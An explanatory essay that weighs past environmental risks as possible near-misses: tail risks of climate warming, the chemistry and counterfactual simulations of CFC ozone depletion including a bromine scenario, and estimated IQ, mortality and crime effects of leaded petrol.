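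Evidence since then supports part of each case. Current projections make 4 °C by 2100 look unlikely, as Burgess and his co-authors argued. But the top of the tracker's range is still 3.4 °C, and the fact that a scenario overstates emissions doesn't show that a society can withstand 3 °C. Kemp's argument about chains of events is harder to test than any temperature projection because it depends on how governments and markets behave under strain. This makes the risk difficult to quantify and is a reason for some skepticism about low estimates.

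Others have tried to estimate the chance of existential catastrophe, a much worse outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). He found no known way for warming to destroy humanity's prospects directly, since large parts of the world would stay habitable even after extreme warming. His figure largely reflects the possibility of mechanisms that scientists have missed. He also treated climate change as a risk factor that makes other disasters, such as a war between great powers, more likely. In a 2024 talk he said that the risk now looked lower than when he wrote the book, because the highest emissions paths had become less plausible and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity.

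John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism community, is more sceptical. In *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) he built several models of direct extinction from warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk, such as through war, was of the same order, though he said it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. He noted that the Earth has been more than 10 °C warmer in the past without mass extinction on land, and that farming has improved much faster than warming is expected to damage it. Past warm periods are limited evidence about the present, because the climate usually changed far more slowly then and no species depended on global trade in grain.

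Ord and Halstead mostly agree about the risk of direct extinction, but differ over how much probability to assign to indirect effects and to errors in the science. Neither estimate conflicts with Kemp's main claim, because a famine that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

Climate change is not a clear example of a near-miss. The circumstances most likely to have prevented a catastrophe are cheap solar power, which cost almost 90% less in 2019 than a decade earlier, and a climate that has so far not proved as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the highest estimates. If solar panels had stayed expensive, the world might still be heading for nearly 4 °C of warming. But it is far from clear that this would kill a substantial share of humanity. Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths over eighty years is about 1% of the people alive today,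 though his model leaves out famine and war. Climate change is also still under way, so it is too early to say that a catastrophe has been avoided.

### Weighing the harm against the gains

People also gained a great deal while burning these fuels. World life expectancy has risen from around 30 years in 1800 to about 73 now, and average income has grown more than tenfold. Fossil fuels powered the pumps, factories, ships and hospitals behind much of that change, and natural gas is still the main raw material for the synthetic fertiliser that helps feed about half the world.

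However, fossil energy seems to account for only part of the rise in life expectancy. The demographer Samuel Preston found in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the gain between the 1930s and the 1960s, and he attributed most of the rest to advances in public health and medicine. Julia Steinberger and colleagues (2020) studied 70 countries from 1971 to 2014 and found that growth in energy use and carbon emissions accounted for at most about a quarter of the improvement in life expectancy, though for most of the growth in income. A quarter would still be several years of life per person. Lelieveld and colleagues (2020) estimated that air pollution from fossil fuels shortens the average life by about 1.1 years. On these figures, the net effect on survival has clearly been positive so far.

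A large net benefit does not show that the tail risk, the small chance of an extreme outcome, was acceptable, just as winning a bet does not change the odds the gambler faced. In 2015, when policies put the world on course for almost 4 °C of warming and the IPCC gave a wide range for climate sensitivity, the risk was considerably larger than it looks now. Nobody had weighed that risk against the gains and accepted it on behalf of everyone who would bear it, many of whom live in countries that burned little fuel.

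If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would amount to about eight million expected deaths among people alive today, or roughly a year and a half of deaths from fossil air pollution at Lelieveld's rate. Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would amount to about 80,000. At either probability, the expected loss is far larger if it includes the generations that would never be born, so the disagreement between Ord and Halstead matters a great deal.

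Burning fossil fuels also has to be compared with what people could have done instead, and giving up energy altogether was never the only alternative. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would produce benefits worth about thirty times their cost by 2020, mostly by preventing early deaths from particle pollution. Americans got those benefits while continuing to burn fossil fuels. The risk of extreme warming comes disproportionately from recent emissions. People have released more than half of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1990, but most of the gain in life expectancy came earlier, with the world average already at about 64 by that year.

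## How close did CFCs come to destroying the ozone layer?

The ozone layer never came close to disappearing. Outside the polar regions, it was on average about 5% thinner than normal at its worst, in the early 1990s, though more than half the ozone over Antarctica vanished each spring. By then governments were already phasing out CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. How narrowly the world avoided worse damage depends on what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing, and on whether the chemical industry could easily have chosen a more dangerous compound.

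Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, where ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules and the freed atoms join intact ones. At sea-level pressure the whole ozone layer would be only about 3 mm thick, but it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the radiation that burns skin and damages plants. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* for the 1995 chemistry award, animals and plants could not live on land without the ozone layer.

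### From the refrigerator to the stratosphere

Early home refrigerators ran on toxic fluids such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked. A lecture in the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque describes severe accidents in which families were sleeping near the machines. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier introduced lead into petrol, found that CFCs could replace these fluids. CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and they were neither flammable nor toxic.

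CFCs were safe because they hardly react with anything. Rain removes many gases from the air, but CFCs barely dissolve in water. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of the water molecule, breaks down many others by pulling off a hydrogen atom, but CFCs have no hydrogen, so they accumulated. In 1973 the independent scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had designed to show that roughly all the CFCs ever made were still in the lower atmosphere (Physics Today, 1995).

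Over several years, winds carry CFCs up into the stratosphere. There they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that oxygen and ozone keep from reaching the ground, and it has enough energy to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. The free chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and an ordinary oxygen molecule. When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms form another oxygen molecule, and the chlorine is free to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to LibreTexts' *Ozone Depletion*. This is how a few parts per billion of chlorine can damage a layer that contains a thousand times as much ozone.

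The cycle stops when the chlorine is bound in a compound that does not attack ozone. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and chlorine monoxide reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Under normal conditions, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in one of these two compounds. Paul Crutzen, the Dutch atmospheric chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, compared the chlorine and nitrogen compounds to two Mafia families whose fighting benefits ozone. The comparison appears in his Nobel lecture, which he later updated for Crutzen and Brauch (2016), *Paul J. Crutzen*.

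Early models included this protection, so they predicted gradual damage high in the stratosphere. In Crutzen's 1974 model, continued CFC use at that year's rate destroyed up to about 40% of the ozone near 40 km. Most ozone is much lower, at around 20 to 25 km, so the whole layer would have lost a far smaller share.

### Why the models missed the ozone hole

In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over its Halley Bay station had been falling by more than 3% a year, on average, since the late 1970s. No model had predicted this. The modellers had worked mainly with reactions between gases, and the ones that mattered happen on the surfaces of cloud particles:

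1. During the months of polar night, strong winds isolate the air over Antarctica and it becomes extremely cold. Below about −73 °C, nitric acid and water freeze into cloud particles.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react as gases, react quickly on these particles. They form chlorine gas (Cl2) and nitric acid.
3. The nitric acid stays in the particles. This takes nitrogen out of the air, so little nitrogen dioxide is left to lock the chlorine up again.
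4. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which start to destroy ozone.
5. Chlorine monoxide builds up until its molecules combine in pairs (Cl2O2). Sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees both chlorine atoms, so the cycle continues.

The pairing matters because the ordinary cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where most of the ozone is. The cycle through pairs needs none, and turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen. Because two molecules of chlorine monoxide have to meet, the speed of this cycle depends on the square of their concentration, so doubling the concentration destroys ozone four times as fast. The clouds also release a larger share of the chlorine as the total rises. A steady increase in CFCs could therefore do little visible harm for decades and then open a hole within a few years. Crutzen called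 the hole a man-made chemical instability, and noted that it appeared in the place farthest from the factories that caused it.

Chemists could have suspected surface reactions earlier. In 1975 Crutzen and two colleagues considered one that turns nitrogen oxides into nitric acid on sulphate particles, which are always present in the lower stratosphere. Laboratory experiments suggested that the reaction was unimportant, and chemists took years to discover that those measurements were grossly wrong. In the meantime, models overestimated the amount of reactive nitrogen in the lower stratosphere, and therefore how well it protected ozone from chlorine.

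### A world without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists use the term "world avoided" for a simulation of what would have happened without a control that governments adopted. The best-known example, *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), assumed that ozone-depleting chemicals were never regulated and that their production grew by 3% a year, which makes it 12 times larger after 85 years. It used a model in which chemistry, radiation and winds all affect one another. This was important because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone changes the temperature and circulation, which in turn change the chemistry.

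In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The losses over the poles, which are seasonal in reality, lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero in five years. The tropics are normally too warm for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, but in the simulation the air there rose faster, and the extra cooling as it expanded eventually made it cold enough for those reactions to begin. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in northern mid-latitude summers had more than doubled.

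Skin cancer is the best-studied consequence for people. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the treaty would be preventing about two million cases a year by 2030. Because 2030 is long before the ozone layer would have collapsed without the treaty, this estimate depends much less on what people might have done later.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, modeled how the extra radiation would affect plants. They fed ozone and weather from a climate model, again with CFCs growing by 3% a year, into a model of the world's vegetation and soils. Their central assumption was that plants take up 3% less carbon for every 10% increase in the ultraviolet light that damages them. The table compares the end of this century with and without the treaty; 100 Dobson units correspond to 1 mm of ozone at sea-level pressure.

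| End of the century | With the treaty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average ozone column (Dobson units) | 325 | 90 |
| Net plant growth (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | 77 | 12 |
| Change in carbon held in plants and soils (billion tonnes) | +45 | −535 |
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 636 | 827 |

Without the treaty, the world would be about 2.5 °C warmer by 2080–2099. About 1.7 °C of this would come from the CFCs themselves, which are powerful greenhouse gases and would warm the planet even if they did not damage ozone. The other 0.85 °C (Young and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 1.0 °C) would come from carbon dioxide that damaged plants and soils could no longer hold. If the 2.5 °C were added to the roughly 2.7 °C that current policies imply, total warming would exceed 5 °C.

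The land carbon estimate is large but not absurd. The missing 580 billion tonnes of carbon is more than people have released from fossil fuels and cement since 1850. It equals about 2,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would add about 1.0 °C of warming at the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. That is slightly more than in the simulation.

The collapse in plant growth is more alarming than the temperature. Plants in the simulation grow at about 15% of the rate they reach with the treaty. Neither study simulated harvests, but if crops suffered a similar decline, most of the world would starve long before 2100. Farmers might protect some crops under ordinary glass, which blocks most UV-B, but they could not cover the world's grain.

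### Would nobody have reacted?

Both simulations assume that people would keep making more CFCs every year despite visible, growing harm. Jenessa Duncombe pointed out in the earth-science magazine Eos that the 2021 scenario requires people not to know that CFCs harm ozone even in the 2040s, when the effects would be obvious. Young and colleagues call their scenario an extreme example and a putative worst case, and they think that damage to vegetation would probably have triggered action well before 2100, even without the 1987 treaty.

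The 3% growth rate in the simulations is plausible, since CFC production had been growing by around 10% a year before 1974, and real concentrations rose faster than 3% a year in the first years that the 2021 simulation covers. The assumption that growth would have continued for decades is hard to believe. A 17% loss of ozone in 2020 would have been more than three times the worst real loss, and instruments on the ground and on satellites would have recorded it. Chemists had known since 1974 which compounds to suspect. The simulations therefore put a bound on the danger from decades of inaction, but they are weak evidence of what was likely to happen.

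A more realistic alternative is that governments would have acted late, say by another twenty years. At 3% growth, yearly production would by then have been 1.8 times higher. In the simulation by Newman and colleagues, tropical ozone collapsed after production had grown more than sevenfold from its 1990 level, so a twenty-year delay would probably not have destroyed the ozone layer.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the unusually cold winter of 2011 would have opened a deep hole over the Arctic, much closer to where people live. The ozone layer would also have recovered slowly. CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, survives in the air for about a century on average, so about half of it would still be there 70 years after emissions stopped. If governments had waited for crops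 to fail before banning CFCs, crops would have kept failing for a long time after the ban.

The late effects on plants are the least certain part. The 3% rule comes from experiments at much lower doses, and the simulation ends with damaging radiation at an average of 4.5 times its normal level, far outside the range anyone has tested in fields and forests. If damage kept rising in proportion, plants would stop taking up carbon altogether at about 4.3 times the normal level. Young and colleagues also applied the same sensitivity to all vegetation, although species differ and some might adapt.

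However, they repeated the simulation with plants only a tenth as sensitive, an effect so small that field experiments would probably miss it. The land still held 325 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, and the extra carbon dioxide added 0.5 °C of warming. The effect remained large because small yearly losses build up over decades and the increase in ultraviolet light is enormous. Their broad result would therefore hold even if the plant data were badly wrong, but not if CFCs were banned earlier.

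### Bromine instead of chlorine

Crutzen's Nobel lecture describes a more worrying scenario, which doesn't depend on people ignoring the evidence for sixty years. Bromine, a close chemical relative of chlorine, also destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle, and Crutzen estimated that it is almost a hundred times as dangerous, atom for atom. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argued in the text published by Crutzen and Brauch, the world would have faced "a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and at all seasons during the 1970s". Chemists would probably have lacked the knowledge to explain it and the instruments to make the critical measurements at the time.

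The difference arises because a smaller share of bromine than of chlorine gets locked up in inactive compounds. Chlorine atoms react readily with methane to form hydrogen chloride. Bromine atoms do not, because bromine's bond with hydrogen is too weak, so little hydrogen bromide forms. Bromine does form a nitrate, but sunlight breaks it apart within minutes. Much of the bromine in the stratosphere is therefore active in daylight everywhere, without polar clouds to release it. Bromine monoxide also reacts with chlorine monoxide in a way that releases both halogens without needing free oxygen atoms, so it destroys ozone effectively in the lower stratosphere, where ozone is thickest.

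Crutzen gave no calculation, but Lovelock's measurements allow a rough one. He found about 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11 over the Atlantic in the early 1970s, and CFC-12 was about twice as abundant, which makes 150 parts per trillion in all. More recent assessments put the potency of bromine at about 60 times that of chlorine, rather than a hundred. If each of those CFC molecules had carried one bromine atom, the bromine would have done as much damage as 9 parts per billion of chlorine.

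Chlorine in the lower atmosphere actually peaked at about 3.7 parts per billion in the early 1990s. If it had kept growing at 3% a year after that, it would have reached 9 parts per billion in the early 2020s, when about a sixth of the world's ozone was gone in the simulation by Newman and colleagues. It would have doubled again by the mid-2040s, around the time of the global collapse in the simulation by Young and colleagues. At the 10% growth of the early 1970s, that last doubling would have taken bromine about seven years. On these figures, the ozone layer would have collapsed around 1980, close to Crutzen's date.

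This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Gases take several years to reach the stratosphere, and molecules with several bromine atoms tend to break up at lower altitudes, some before reaching it. The factor of 60 also partly reflects reactions between bromine and chlorine, so it would be smaller in air with less chlorine. These corrections could delay the collapse by years, but it would still have come decades earlier than from uncontrolled CFCs.

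It is harder to judge how likely industry was to choose bromine. Manufacturers sold bromine compounds called halons for fire extinguishers, and one of them also served as a refrigerant at very low temperatures, so using bromine was technically feasible. But seawater contains about 300 times as much chlorine as bromine, and chlorine was far cheaper to produce in bulk, so industry had a strong commercial reason to prefer it. That preference had nothing to do with ozone, because, as Crutzen noted, nobody worried about releasing either element into the atmosphere before 1974.

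### Luck and response

Crutzen concluded that people had been "extremely lucky". He also thought the ozone hole could easily have been missed, because its discovery depended on the British Antarctic Survey, which had kept measuring ozone in harsh conditions since the late 1950s. Without those measurements, he argued, there would have been less urgency about the treaty, and a hole could have formed in the north as well. This seems overstated. A NASA satellite had recorded the same losses and researchers at a Japanese station had noticed unusually low ozone, so somebody else would probably have reported the hole within a year or two.

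The more important luck was that chlorine, which nobody had chosen for its effect on ozone, is bound in harmless compounds most of the time and destroyed ozone quickly only where the air was extremely cold. This left more than a decade between the first warning and the ozone hole, and roughly another half century before the ozone layer would have collapsed globally.

The response to ozone depletion was not bound to succeed. Richard Stolarski, who in the 1970s helped work out how chlorine affects ozone and later co-authored the 2009 simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did. Given the actual properties of CFCs, the response deserves most of the credit for avoiding a collapse of the ozone layer, but it also had a wide margin for error. Governments, companies and scientists would all have had to fail for decades before billions of people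 were in danger, so CFCs were not a near-miss for global catastrophe, although they came close to causing much more harm than they did.

The bromine case is closer to a near-miss, since it changes only one commercial decision. Even then, catastrophe would have depended on how quickly scientists found the cause. They would have seen the ozone layer thinning, because a worldwide network had been measuring it since the 1950s. Explaining the Antarctic hole took about two years, but by then chemists had studied chlorine in the stratosphere for more than a decade. In a bromine world they would have started with almost nothing. The most persistent common halon lasts about 70 years in the air, so if governments had banned it in 1980, about half of what was there would still remain around 2030.

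## How much harm did leaded fuel do?

Leaded petrol put a poison directly into the air people breathed, whereas CFCs threatened them indirectly, through the ozone layer. It was the main source of lead in Americans' blood from the 1940s to the late 1980s, and most other countries burned it too. It lowered children's intelligence by several IQ points on average in the worst years, and it probably caused millions of deaths from heart disease. The evidence on children is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, and the best-known global totals also count harm from many other sources of lead.

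### From the engine to the bloodstream

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. Compressing the mixture harder gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but it also heats the mixture, and beyond a certain point pockets of it explode before the flame reaches them. Drivers hear this as knocking, and it can wreck the engine. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. The compound breaks down in the cylinder into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that cause the explosions. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and kept selling it despite warnings from public health experts.

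Lead oxide would have fouled the engine, so manufacturers also added chlorine and bromine compounds that turned it into lead salts, which left with the exhaust. People inhaled some of these salts, according to the review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The rest settled on streets, soil and crops, where the lead stayed for decades. Young children swallow dust from their hands and toys and absorb four to five times as much of the lead around them as adults do, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

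Tetraethyl lead is more dangerous than the lead in exhaust. It dissolves in fat, so it passes easily through the skin and into the brain (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2019, *The social cost of leaded gasoline*). It killed some of the workers who made it, but most of the public was exposed to the lead only after it had gone through an engine.

Half of the lead in a person's blood clears in about a month, but lead in bone takes decades. A blood test therefore mostly shows recent exposure, and removing lead from petrol lowers blood lead quickly. When Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, 57.8% of its children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). A year later the figure was 25.7%, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

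American children had much higher blood lead levels in the 1970s. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, cite averages for 1976–1980 of 14.9 µg/dL among White children aged three to five and 20.8 µg/dL among Black children. The estimated preindustrial level was 0.016 µg/dL, about a thousand times lower.

### Why there is no known safe dose

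Lead harms the brain largely because it resembles calcium. Nerve cells use calcium to release the chemicals that carry signals between them, and lead disrupts this process by taking calcium's place. It also weakens the barrier that keeps many toxins in the blood out of the brain. The damage is worst in early childhood, when the brain is still forming its connections, and it appears to be permanent. In adults, lead raises blood pressure, hardens the arteries and makes clots more likely, all of which can contribute to heart attacks.

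American health officials long treated moderate amounts of lead in the blood as harmless. Before 1970 they regarded a child's level as excessive only at 60 µg/dL or more, which often came with anaemia or brain damage. They cut the figure to 40 in 1971 and to 10 by 1991, as researchers kept finding harm at lower levels. The current figure, 3.5 µg/dL, is a statistical cutoff rather than a safety limit. It marks the 2.5% of young American children with the most lead in their blood, as *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* explains.

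The most influential estimate of the damage comes from Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*. They pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia that had followed them from birth or infancy. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how stimulating the home was. The curve that fitted best was logarithmic:

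IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead / lower blood lead).

Each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 15 to 30, so each additional microgram per deciliter does more harm at low levels than at high ones.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
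| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Nobody has established why the curve is steepest at low levels of lead. One suggestion is that cells activate their defences only at higher levels, so they have little protection against small amounts. Lanphear and colleagues considered several mechanisms plausible but could not link their result to any of them.

The formula cannot hold down to zero lead, because it would imply an infinite loss. Only 5% of the children had less than 2.4 µg/dL when they took the IQ test, so the data provide little evidence about the effects of trace amounts. "No known safe dose" means that researchers have not found a level below which the harm disappears, not that they have measured harm at every level.

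The psychologist Claire Ernhart, whose data were part of the pooled analysis, disputed the result. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she argued that the adjustments had not fully captured parents' intelligence and conditions at home, which might explain part of the link. Poor families often live with more lead and have fewer other advantages, so imperfect adjustment would make lead look more harmful than it is.

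Later work supports an effect of roughly the same size. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, mention errors in the 2005 analysis, including a miscalculation of blood lead in one of the seven studies. They pooled twelve newer studies and found a loss of 2.45 points per logarithmic unit, close to the original 2.70. But the studies' results varied so much that they would expect a new study to find anything from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 1.5. They also left out studies that had not used a logarithmic scale, so their result provides little evidence about the curve's shape.

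Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, estimate a learning loss of 0.12 standard deviations per logarithmic unit, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. That would be 1.8 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points.

A study of Glasgow provides only weak evidence against the steep curve. In *Life Unleaded*, Higney (2023) compared siblings who grew up before and after the city treated its water to reduce lead. School results improved in neighbourhoods with many lead pipes but not in those with few. But the treatment could help only a few children in a neighbourhood with few lead pipes.

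### The IQ points Americans lost

McFarland and colleagues used this research to estimate the total IQ loss among Americans alive in 2015. Government surveys had measured the blood lead of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when no national measurements existed, they estimated blood lead from petrol sales. They then converted each birth year's blood lead into lost IQ points, using figures based on the 2005 analysis.

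The estimated total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. More than 170 million people, over half the US population, had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood in early childhood.

A loss of 5.9 IQ points is hard to notice in one child, but across a population it greatly changes how many people have very low or very high scores. If scores follow the usual bell curve with an average of 100, and everyone loses 5.9 points, the share of people below 70, the range of intellectual disability, rises from 2.3% to 5.4%. The share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 0.8%.

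The weakest step is the estimate for the years before 1976. Children's blood lead followed petrol sales very closely from 1976 to 1993, but Americans were also removing lead from household paint and food cans then, so a calculation based on petrol alone overstates petrol's effect. McFarland and colleagues reply that blood lead rose and fell with the use of leaded petrol in many countries, at different times. They also think they may have underestimated the loss, because blood tests don't fully capture how much lead a child has taken in over the years.

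Their total of 824 million points covers lead from every source, though petrol was the largest until the late 1980s. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* makes the common mistake of attributing the whole total to leaded petrol.

### Deaths among adults

It is harder to show that lead kills adults, because people with more lead in their blood also tend to be poorer, live in older houses and breathe dirtier air. Governments also cut lead and other pollutants at about the same time, partly because the catalytic converters that clean up exhaust do not work with leaded petrol. Hollingsworth and Rudik avoided these problems by studying American motor racing, which was exempt from the ban on leaded petrol. One three-hour race released as much lead as the average airport did in a year. In 2007 the racing organisations NASCAR and ARCA switched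 to unleaded fuel but kept racing at the same tracks.

The two economists compared counties that hosted races with counties that did not, before and after the switch to unleaded fuel. Every 100,000 miles of racing on leaded fuel raised lead in the air within 50 miles by about 14% over the following week, and unleaded races had no such effect. In race counties, the share of children with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood was about 17% higher before the switch than after it. After the switch, deaths among people aged 65 and over fell by 1.7% in race counties relative to the others, and by 0.8% in neighbouring counties. Deaths from diabetes, suicide and drug overdoses, which lead should not affect, did not change in response to the switch.

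The 2007 switch came just before a deep recession, which could have affected race counties differently. Hollingsworth and Rudik reply that death rates there stayed lower after the economy recovered. The size of the effect is more puzzling, since the races added very little lead to people's blood. The published version of *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2021) puts the damage at more than $1,100 per gram of lead. A gallon of ordinary petrol in the 1970s contained about 2.5 grams, and Americans burned roughly 100 billion gallons a year. At $1,100 a gram, the damage would come to about $275 trillion a year, more than twice what the world now produces. Either each gram does far less damage when exposure is already high, as with IQ, or the estimate is too large. Either way, it cannot be used to work out how many people leaded petrol killed in the 1970s.

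The highest global estimate comes from the economist Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank. They calculated in 2023 that lead caused about 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019, according to WYSO (2023), an American public radio station. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs a large project on the causes of death worldwide, had estimated 850,000 for that year. IHME counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, whereas Larsen and Sánchez-Triana included other effects, such as hardened arteries. They extrapolated from American data to the rest of the world. Michael Brauer, who led IHME's work on lead, questioned their figure, but his team's preliminary estimate for the project's next edition was 1.57 million.

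The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* examines the higher figure. The curve Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used implies that people with 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, the average in low- and middle-income countries, are 1.5 times as likely to die of heart disease or stroke as people with none, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 1.9. By the method researchers use for air pollution, lead would account for a third of such deaths among people at that level (1 − 1/1.5), but the share could be as low as 9% or as high as 47%.

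The researcher then compared this with the racetrack results. He estimated that the races had raised children's average blood lead by about 0.1 µg/dL and caused 37 extra deaths from heart disease and stroke per 100,000 older people. Multiplying by 50 to reach 5 µg/dL gives 1,850 extra deaths, which would roughly double the usual rate. He concluded that 5.5 million was "big, but not implausible", but he had found only two studies of this kind and wanted more. The comparison is fragile because it multiplies the effect of a tiny change by 50, which is valid only if deaths rise in proportion to blood lead. More than half of the extra deaths near racetracks were from causes other than heart disease and stroke, which suggests that something besides lead may have contributed.

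IHME's estimate of 850,000 is probably too low, because lead damages arteries in other ways besides raising blood pressure. The estimate of 5.5 million could be right, but it depends on one curve from one country.

### What comes from petrol and what does not

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, 95% of them in low- and middle-income countries. By then almost every country had banned leaded petrol for cars, so very little of this loss came from new exhaust. Sánchez-Triana said that the problem is "far away from solved", but that many people believe the phase-out solved it.

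Lead now reaches children in many other ways. In low- and middle-income countries, small workshops break open old vehicle batteries and melt down the lead, often near homes. Some potters use lead glazes, some cookware makers melt scrap metal that contains lead, and some spice sellers brighten turmeric with a yellow lead compound. Fewer than half of the world's countries have legally binding controls on lead in paint. The charity Pure Earth tested hundreds of pots, pans and dishes from 25 low- and middle-income countries, and about half exceeded official limits for lead. Larsen told AFP that researchers still know little about how much each source contributes (Medical Xpress, 2023).

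Some lead from petrol remains in city soil and in the bones of older adults, which slowly release it into the blood. Part of the 2019 death toll is therefore due to petrol burned decades earlier, but nobody has worked out how much. The combustion engine is also partly responsible for lead exposure from battery recycling, because most vehicles use a lead battery to start the engine.

| Estimate | People covered | Harm | Lead counted |
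|---|---|---|---|
| McFarland and colleagues | Americans alive in 2015 | 824 million IQ points | All childhood lead, mostly from petrol before the late 1980s |
| Hollingsworth and Rudik | Americans aged 65 and over near racetracks | 1.7% fewer deaths after the switch | Racing fuel only |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | Children under five in 2019 | 765 million IQ points | All sources, with little new petrol lead |
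| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana | Adults in 2019 | 5.5 million deaths | All sources, including some old petrol lead |
| IHME | Adults in 2019 | 850,000 deaths | The same, but only through blood pressure |

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated that children in low- and middle-income countries lose an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead, exactly what McFarland and colleagues estimated for Americans born in the late 1960s. But the figures match only because the two teams used different curves to convert blood lead into IQ loss. Most of those Americans had had more than 15 µg/dL of lead in their blood, about three times the average in poorer countries today, and on the logarithmic curve that difference should amount to about three IQ points. The matching figures therefore don't show that children in poorer countries now lose as much as American children did at the peak of leaded petrol.

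### Lead and crime

Violent crime in the United States rose from the 1960s and fell sharply from the early 1990s, about twenty years after lead in petrol had risen and fallen in a similar way. Some researchers concluded that lead had damaged children's self-control and made them more violent as adults. Reyes (2007), in *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?*, tested this by comparing states where lead exposure fell at different speeds. Rick Nevin, an economic consultant, attributed as much as 90% of the fall in violent crime to the fall in lead exposure.

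Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies. They found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave other results unpublished. Imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true effect, but in this literature the low results were mostly missing. In the seven studies with designs that could separate lead from poverty and other causes, the average effect on crime was close to zero.

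Kevin Drum, a journalist who had done much to popularise the lead hypothesis, replied on his blog Jabberwocking that negative results might be rare because lead really does increase crime. That could explain some of the gap. But if the true effect is small, as the best-designed studies suggest, some small studies should still find negative effects by chance. Higney and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between the studies might also have produced the uneven pattern.

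After correcting for the bias, they estimated that a 10% fall in lead reduces crime by about 0.9%. Children's blood lead fell by 88% in the United States between 1976 and 2009, which would mean about 8% fewer homicides. The homicide rate fell by 54%, so lead would account for about 15% of the decline. The range in Higney's thesis is 7% to 28%.

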